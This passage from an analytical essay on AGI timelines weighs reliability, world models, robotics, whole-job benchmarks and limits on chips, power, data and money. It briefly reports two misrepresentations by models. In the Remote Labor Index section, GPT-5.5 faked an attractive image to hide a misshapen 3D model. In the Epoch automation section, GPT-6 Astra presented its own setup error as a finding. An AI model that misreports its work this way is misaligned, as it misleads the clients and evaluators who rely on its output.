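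The real lag is therefore probably longer than 22 months. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 207 times shorter than the 50% horizon. That is a gap of 7.7 doublings, or 28 months. But current tests can't measure such high success rates well. Opus 4.6 had only 82 short tasks, and a 2% shortfall on 82 tasks is fewer than two tasks, so a couple of badly written ones could explain all of it.

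Growth in the horizons at higher success rates is a better test of whether reliability is a barrier. At 80% success, the best horizon rose from 25 minutes in August 2025 to about three hours in April 2026, doubling every 2.8 months, which is at least as fast as the trend at 50%. No comparable record exists for 99%, and persistent unusual failures could still keep the 99% horizon short.

Checking an AI's results can make up for much of its unreliability. Suppose an AI succeeds half the time, its failures are independent, and a computer can recognize a correct result. Seven attempts then give it a 99.2% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5⁷). Extra attempts won't help if the AI misunderstands the task the same way every time. They also won't help if nobody can tell which result is right, so unreliability does the most damage in work that is hardest to check.

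### False statements

Models also hallucinate, meaning they state things that aren't true. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) listed hallucination among AI's continuing weaknesses, along with long-term planning and some forms of abstract reasoning.

Ordinary scoring encourages false statements. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model scores higher on average by guessing, even when the guess has only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, so the model scores higher by answering "I don't know". Developers can therefore reduce guessing by changing the scores, but only for questions whose answers they can check.

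Small error rates add up in long documents. If each statement has a 99.5% chance of being true and the errors are independent, a report with 100 statements has a 39% chance of containing at least one error. A model that can look up its sources will catch many of these errors. It will have more trouble checking a claim about why a client is unhappy, because no database contains the reason.

AGI doesn't have to avoid all such errors, because people misremember and fail too. An AI that completed 99% of year-long projects would be far more reliable than most professionals. The right standard is roughly human reliability, which AI could reach well before the dates given above for 99% success.

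By that standard, reliability is a weak reason for a long timeline. Current systems are unreliable on long tasks, but they are improving quickly, and even the pessimistic estimates add only a few years. The need for judgment that is hard to check is a better reason, and someone could reasonably give it a 10–15% chance of delaying AGI past 2036. Much of that chance overlaps with the chance that continual learning delays AGI, because an AI that could learn from years of experience in a job could also acquire the judgment the job requires.

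## Whether AI can handle the physical world and whole jobs

In most tests of AI's learning, judgment and reliability, a model receives text, images or files and produces more of the same. Some skeptics think a system could excel at such tests and still not be generally intelligent, either because it doesn't understand the physical world or because a job is more than a collection of tasks.

### LeCun's case for world models

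Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, to build an alternative to language models. His company, AMI, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that a system can use to predict what will happen and to plan. For example, a person carrying a full cup toward a closed door can foresee the spill and put the cup down first.

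LeCun argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Whether the child has taken in more data depends on how we count it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which makes 115 terabytes, about twice the size of Llama 3 70B's training text. But most of what the eye takes in repeats what it took in a moment earlier, and counting sight in tokens, as before, gives the child far less data than the model. LeCun's better point is that text leaves out much of what children learn, such as how a cup feels as it starts to tip.

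His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the movement of every leaf in the background, which is both impossible and useless. A JEPA predicts only a summary of what comes next:

1. An encoder turns each video frame into a short list of numbers that should keep what matters and drop the rest.
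2. A predictor takes those numbers and a possible action, and estimates the numbers for the next frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to bring the estimate closer to the numbers for the frame that actually followed.
4. To act, the system tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one that ends closest to the numbers for a picture of the goal.

Step 3 can fail if the encoder gives every frame the same numbers, because the predictions would then always be correct but useless. According to *LeWorldModel* (2026), one earlier system avoided this with a seven-part training objective, which made training unstable. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a simpler rule that forces the numbers to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

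The best-known result comes from Meta's V-JEPA 2. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the model learned from over a million hours of internet video and only 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then move objects with a robot arm it had no data from. But the search in step 4 is slow, as *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out. Comparing 500 plans of five actions each means running the predictor 2,500 times before the arm moves. LeWAM addresses this by having the same model suggest promising actions, so that the search starts from good guesses.

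LeCun and colleagues at New York University have also built a world model that adapts while it plans, for example when an object weighs less than expected (NYU CDS, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature*, 2026). But Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 showed that current world models remain brittle. So far these systems have mostly moved objects and navigated, which is far from showing that AGI needs them.

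### Language models that control robots

If language models understood nothing about the physical world, they should be very bad at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

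GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at robot tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

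Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, in which language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. But on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model completes only one in ten. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation.

Playground calculates that the success rate would reach 90% in a year at the pace since September, but only about 25% at the slower pace of the previous two years. The slower figure deserves more weight than Playground's headline gives it, because most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart. Astra also does far better with robots than its coding scores predict, and Playground suggests that companies have started training models for robots directly. If so, the gains are evidence that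 training improves robot control, but weaker evidence that skill at on-screen tasks carries over to robots.

A model's success also depends on how it connects to the robot. Anthropic found in 2026 that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. Balancing requires corrections many times a second, but a language model can take seconds to make a decision. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* describes this delay as a current limitation that can probably be overcome.

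These results make it hard to argue that language models have no world model at all. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to predict the patrols in an unfamiliar game, and that program does the job LeCun describes, although it is code rather than something a network learned from video. This approach works when the rules are few and fixed, but nobody can write down the rules for how a damp towel will fold.

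An inability to fold towels delays AI that can do every occupation, but not AGI defined as AI that can do cognitive work. LeCun's objection would matter for cognitive AGI if planning a product launch or a clinical trial required the kind of model he wants to build. Such planning might require it, but the failures so far are mostly in handling objects. The objection deserves perhaps 5% as a separate reason to expect AGI after 2036, because most of the risk is already included in the chance that AGI needs a new paradigm.

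### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, whose forecast from computing power failed, is better known for observing in the 1980s that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* describes this paradox in terms of computation, with high-level reasoning needing little and basic physical skills needing a great deal.

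Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving are harder to automate than abstract reasoning. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and we are bad at it. A newer explanation is that AI has much less data to learn physical skills from. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, but hardly anyone has recorded how their fingers move during tasks like tying a shoelace.

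Factories have long avoided the problem by keeping everything in a fixed place. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, and millions now weld and lift in factories without needing much information about their surroundings. Things in a home don't stay in fixed places, so robots there have to learn, usually from people who operate them remotely and repeat a task hundreds of times. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he had expected spreading peanut butter and inserting keys to require a sense of force. Robots with only cameras learned to do both from more demonstrations, and he concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. That favors the explanation that robots lack data, which is the more hopeful one because companies can collect data much faster than evolution did.

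### Driverless cars

Driving shows how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a service. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a 2,850-mile trip across America, while the people inside worked the accelerator and brake. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course with nobody aboard. In 2020 Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, 25 years after the first demonstration and 15 after the second. Most of the world still has no such service.

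In 1995, humans steered the missing 2%, about 50 miles, which included the difficult situations. Proving safety is also slow. American drivers have roughly 1.25 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its driverless cars were no worse, a company would need them to cover about 240 million miles without a fatal accident, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of doing that.

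Someone who expects AI surgeons or pilots to arrive quickly should take this history seriously. It is a poorer guide to office work, where a bad draft usually matters little and someone can reject it before it does any harm. The history also partly reflects the time it takes to prove that a system is safe and get permission to use it, so AI able to do all cognitive work could exist for years before anyone allowed it to do the dangerous parts.

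### Tests on whole paid projects

The other claim about on-screen work is that doing tasks well is not the same as doing a job. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is closer to real jobs than most benchmarks because it uses projects that clients paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 of them across 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Together they took professionals more than 6,000 hours. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, so most of this work was modestly paid.

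An AI gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human judges compare it with the professional's version, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to July 2026, and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives the later scores from Anthropic's comparison.

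| System | Results from | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The odds of success rose from about 0.026 to 0.7 in about 13 months, doubling roughly every 2.7 months. At that rate, the score would pass 90% in the fall of 2027. But part of the rise came from better software, including a second agent that criticizes the work until it accepts the result. The Center also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models in July. The remaining projects may also be harder.

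When the Center replaced the human judges with an AI, GPT-5.5's score rose from 6.3% to 17.9%. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was misshapen. Catching this requires opening the 3D model in the right program and looking at it, which AI judges are bad at for the same reasons AI workers are.

The index gives another reason to be careful with METR's trend. On these projects, the models' success rate does not fall as the time a professional needed rises. The models can't yet transcribe music, which a trained person does quickly, but they finish in minutes some jobs that take people hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate time horizons for this kind of work.

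### What whole projects leave out

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even very high scores on these benchmarks would not mean that AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An employee, unlike a freelancer given a clear brief, also has to find out what the client wants, remember past disagreements with suppliers, and notice when the plan no longer makes sense.

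*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work. In October 2026 the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but their work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented this as a discovery about those models. Fable 5.1 designed a graphic too crowded to communicate much. But Epoch dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that six models, including those two, again fell short of the standard for employees in November.

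In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses a narrower test, whether AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" passes. He acknowledges that the test leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. If AGI is defined by cognitive work, only the first of these exclusions is justified. Persuading a hesitant client or calming an angry team takes thought, even if no benchmark measures it well.

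### Erdil's case for the 2040s

Ege Erdil made the most quantitative case for a long timeline in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025). His median forecast was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he meant "literally everything" people can do remotely, which is stricter than most definitions of AGI.

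His first reason is that revenue growth slows. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. Nvidia's revenue would have to double about seven times to reach that, which would take seven or eight years if its past exponential trend continued. But he expected the growth rate to fall by around 30% with each doubling, so that each would take about 1.43 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, seven would then take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant rate. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how much growth slows. He cites internet companies as a precedent, because their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

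He also doubted that AI could accelerate its own development much before it had automated a large part of the economy. He argued that research is as messy as other work and needs experiments and real-world data as well as thought. He gave only about a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration in software over the next decade without a large increase in chips.

Erdil extended Moravec's paradox to office work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation. In early 2025, they were less than ten times faster at online research. If this advantage keeps shrinking as tasks get closer to what brains evolved to do, the last kinds of remote work to be automated will need about as much computation as the brains of the people who do them now. He therefore estimated when all AI systems together would have more computing power than all human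 brains, and judged that this would happen by about 2045.

Events have weakened the second argument most. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI. AI had automated only a small part of the economy by then. A doubling at one company is far short of a tenfold increase, but Erdil did not expect a substantial acceleration this early. Revenue has also grown faster than he expected. He put the whole industry's revenue at the low tens of billions of dollars a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion by July 2026. His point about cost has held up better, since a robot task at $115 is far from cheap labor.

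Erdil's median date for full automation has also moved earlier, to 2040, according to Patel in 2026. If that includes physical work, his date for remote work alone must have moved by more than five years. Either way, his timeline is still long, but it is for a milestone that requires enough chips to do everyone's work, not just one system that could do it.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from what people do with it. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They think its effects could be enormous but expect them to take decades.

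In a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People start using the products, then slowly change how they work to take advantage of them. Each stage has its own delays, and a test of a model shows little about whether a product is useful.

Electricity is an example of the last stage. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but many just used one to replace the steam engine that drove all their machines through shafts and belts, which helped only a little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

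Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But that figure counts uses such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, which is much easier than reorganizing a hospital. A study in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found that freelance projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours than others, which suggests that clients are so far hiring people to help with AI as well as replacing people with it.

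Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about slow adoption, and AGI could still arrive in 2028. Slow adoption delays milestones that require AI to be doing the work, such as a collapse in employment, but it doesn't delay the development of a system able to do that work. They also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, but that is a separate argument, which slow adoption doesn't support.

Slow adoption could limit AI's abilities if it can learn some jobs only by doing them, because employers who keep it out would also deprive it of the experience it needs. This would slow progress more in medicine or law than in programming, where AI companies can give it that experience themselves.

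## Whether chips, power, data and money will run short

AI progress could slow even if AGI requires no fundamentally new methods. The computation used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Many people with short timelines expect AGI to arrive while that growth lasts. If AGI takes longer, AI will have to improve with inputs that grow more slowly.

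| Growth in computation per year | Years for a further hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 |

If computation were all that mattered, a fall from fourfold to 1.5-fold growth would stretch 3.3 years of progress to more than 11.

### Chips

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant.

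The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than this because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI expects growth to slow then, but not stop, because chips will keep improving and companies can still train new models with the computing power they have.

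AI chip production depends on several scarce parts. Each chip uses advanced packaging to join a processor to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processors. They could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but getting more memory required new production capacity.

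Packaging has since become easier to get. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* projects that the shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026. Memory is still scarce, and by May it made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The memory maker Micron has said the shortage could last beyond 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* reports. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Epoch AI expects advanced processors to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

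The most definite limit is the number of machines that print those processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the number in operation grows by just 20% a year. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects about 700 of them by 2030 and estimates that it takes 3.5 to supply a gigawatt of AI chips, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with him. At that rate, 700 machines could supply 200 gigawatts if all of them were used for AI chips.

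A ceiling of 200 gigawatts by 2030 would still let total computing power roughly double every year, though that is well below today's growth rate. This assumes that 200 gigawatts is everything installed by then, not one year's output, and that AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. Power would then grow 6.7-fold in five years. Chips also do about 40% more computation per watt each year, which compounds to 5.4-fold over the same period. Together, these would increase total computing power 36-fold.

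Some past gains in chips can't be repeated. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says there is little or no room to go further. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Raw computing power therefore understates how much work new chips can do.

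### Power

In November 2026 the largest AI data center was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of the site's computers at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. By Epoch AI's count, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

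According to a summary quoted by Human Progress, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the largest system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if trends continued. A site starting at New Carlisle's level would need 3.1 doublings to reach that, which at the recent rate would take until mid-2029.

Developers may not be able to keep up that rate, because they need permits and large connections to the grid. The sites they have announced suggest that growth will slow somewhat. In Epoch AI's data, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Planned sites would raise it from 1.1 million H100 equivalents (a measure based on Nvidia's 2022 chip) in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling every ten months. Actual growth could be slower if construction is delayed, or faster if developers build sites they haven't announced.

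Dylan Patel doubts that power will be the limit. According to the summary *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, he thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year with gas plants, nuclear restarts and grid upgrades. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that worldwide data center demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would require adding about 25 gigawatts a year from a starting point of 30. If Patel is roughly right, power shortages will delay particular sites but will not stop growth.

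### Data

Of these inputs, only human text has a fairly fixed stock. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text exist, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. The stock is about 20 times the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Developers usually enlarge the model in proportion to the data, so training on 20 times the data would mean a model 20 times the size and 400 times the computation. If computation grows fourfold a year, it will reach that level in 4.3 years, in late 2028.

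But AI has already improved a great deal without more text. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

This kind of training needs problems instead of text. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warned in May 2025 that suitable problems might run short, but companies can make more. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that supplying this training is now most of Scale AI's work.

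Models can also produce training data. Nvidia and Microsoft trained reasoning models partly on worked solutions from stronger models, which let them catch up cheaply. But to surpass every existing model, a developer needs a way to tell which of its own model's solutions are right. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to stop progress in mathematics or programming, where solutions are easier to check, but it could slow it considerably in work that is hard to check.

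### Money

Spending has grown faster than most analysts expected. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts investment by the largest cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect it to rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay roughly flat until 2030.

The table estimates how fast the world's AI computing power would grow if they are right. It assumes that computing power tripled in 2025, that the amount of computation chips do per dollar doubles every two and a half years, that chips' share of spending stays constant and that no chips wear out.

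| Year | Investment | Growth in total computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | 2.6-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.2-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.8-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.5-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.5-fold |

So growth could fall to 1.5-fold a year by 2029 just because spending stopped rising, without any crash or shortage. But these analysts have been too cautious before. The Next Web (2026) reports that their forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

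Continuing to grow fourfold a year would be much harder. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's chips, investment would have to more than double each year to sustain that pace. Even if it only doubled, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

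The cloud companies are also running out of spare cash. Their investment has been growing by 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. Epoch AI expected investment to overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies remain profitable, but they must spend savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing investment.

The Bank of England warned in November that borrowing for AI adds to the risks in the global financial system. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

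Anthropic's spending plans depend heavily on continued growth. It had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did then, they would equal less than three years of revenue at the late-2027 rate.

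Lenders have so far been willing to bet on this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to computing projects that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The largest deal raised $34.5 billion to buy chips for Anthropic to lease. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of it. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%.

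Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, while The Information describes capital as the main emerging bottleneck. Epoch AI has the better evidence for the next year or so. But if demand fell, a supplier that guarantees its own customer's debts could lose sales and also have to cover those debts. Money therefore looks like the input most likely to run short suddenly. A crash would leave existing chips in place, so AI would probably keep improving, but more slowly.

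### The one-time rise in reinforcement learning

Some of the recent speed may come from scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, which companies can do only once. Suppose a company spends 100 units of computation on pretraining a model and one unit on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only 9%, from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 200. A third raises it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times the previous total and would take well over a year to reach if total computation grew fourfold each year. The first two increases can happen within months, but after that reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computation.

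OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that, at that pace, reinforcement learning would catch up with total training computation perhaps within a year, and progress in reasoning might then slow.

Greenblatt suspected in 2025 that much of that year's gain was a one-time bump from o3, and expected time horizons to double every 170 days. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to seven-month doublings for the same reason.

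So far, the slowdown hasn't appeared. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's level would have produced a horizon of about 11 hours by September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours. This happened even though reinforcement learning now takes a large share of some budgets. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor used more computation for reinforcement learning on one of its models than had gone into pretraining its base model.

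One possible reason is that companies have resumed scaling up pretraining. Wiblin attributes a jump in Anthropic's results in spring 2026 to a new base model, rumored to be five times the size of the last. In July he thought Anthropic had returned to its old pace, but METR's October assessment points to a more lasting acceleration. Another possible reason is AI's own contribution to research.

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so companies pay for the gains again with every query. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from making answers 100 times as long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that this estimate rests on little data, and that the cost of a given level of capability falls fast.

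The argument about the one-time rise is still sound, since no part of a budget can grow faster than the whole forever. But the predicted slowdown would only return progress to its earlier pace, at which METR's trend would still reach year-long tasks by about 2030. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts of AGI in 2027, but not to expect a long wait.

### How far better algorithms make up for slower growth

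Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* argues that o1's large gains came from a better training method rather than much more training computation. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that effective compute, which also counts better methods, grows about tenfold a year, while raw computation grows three- to fourfold. Better methods therefore account for roughly threefold growth a year.

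Suppose computation grows fourfold a year and better methods make it three times as effective each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Suppose growth in computation then falls to 1.5-fold a year at the end of 2029. The table shows when AI would reach different levels of effective compute, depending on whether methods keep improving at the same rate.

| Increase needed from the end of 2026 | No slowdown | Computation slows | Methods also slow, to twofold |
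|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2029 | Autumn 2029 |
| A millionfold | Mid-2032 | Early 2034 | Autumn 2035 |
| A billionfold | Spring 2035 | Autumn 2038 | Early 2042 |

Nobody knows which row applies to AGI. At twelvefold growth a year, a 1,700-fold increase takes three years, and a millionfold increase would take about twice as long.

The last column matters because researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a chip shortage could slow improvements in methods as well as growth in computing power. Automated research could instead make methods improve faster than threefold.

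A shortage of inputs therefore delays AGI most if AGI is already fairly far off. It produces a long timeline only if growth slows around 2029 and AGI needs much more than a millionfold increase. If the first has a 50% chance and the second 20%, the chance of both is 10%. That seems a reasonable estimate, but the shortage overlaps with the other obstacles. AI that lacked continual learning, for example, might need far more computation to compensate.

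### Deliberate slowing

Governments and companies could also slow AI on purpose. In 2026 more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development, rather than for an immediate halt.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If AGI were four such models away, the waits would delay it by 8 to 12 months. Amodei opposes a general pause.

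Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. This could cause a much longer delay, because nobody knows how long the safeguards would take to develop.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of that proposal's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals was binding in early December.

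The concentration of chip production would make a slowdown easier to enforce. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, so a few governments could restrict the supply. American export controls have already forced the Chinese company Huawei to make its chips through a separate supply chain, and Huawei's chips were only about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. But smugglers get around the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

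Most forecasts assume that no one will deliberately slow AI development, partly because political decisions are harder to extrapolate than chip sales. This assumption also makes the forecasts more useful to governments, which need to know what will happen if they do nothing. A credible warning of AGI in 2028 makes it more likely that governments will delay it. If they do, and AGI arrives in 2033, the warning may still have been right that AGI was technically possible in 2028.
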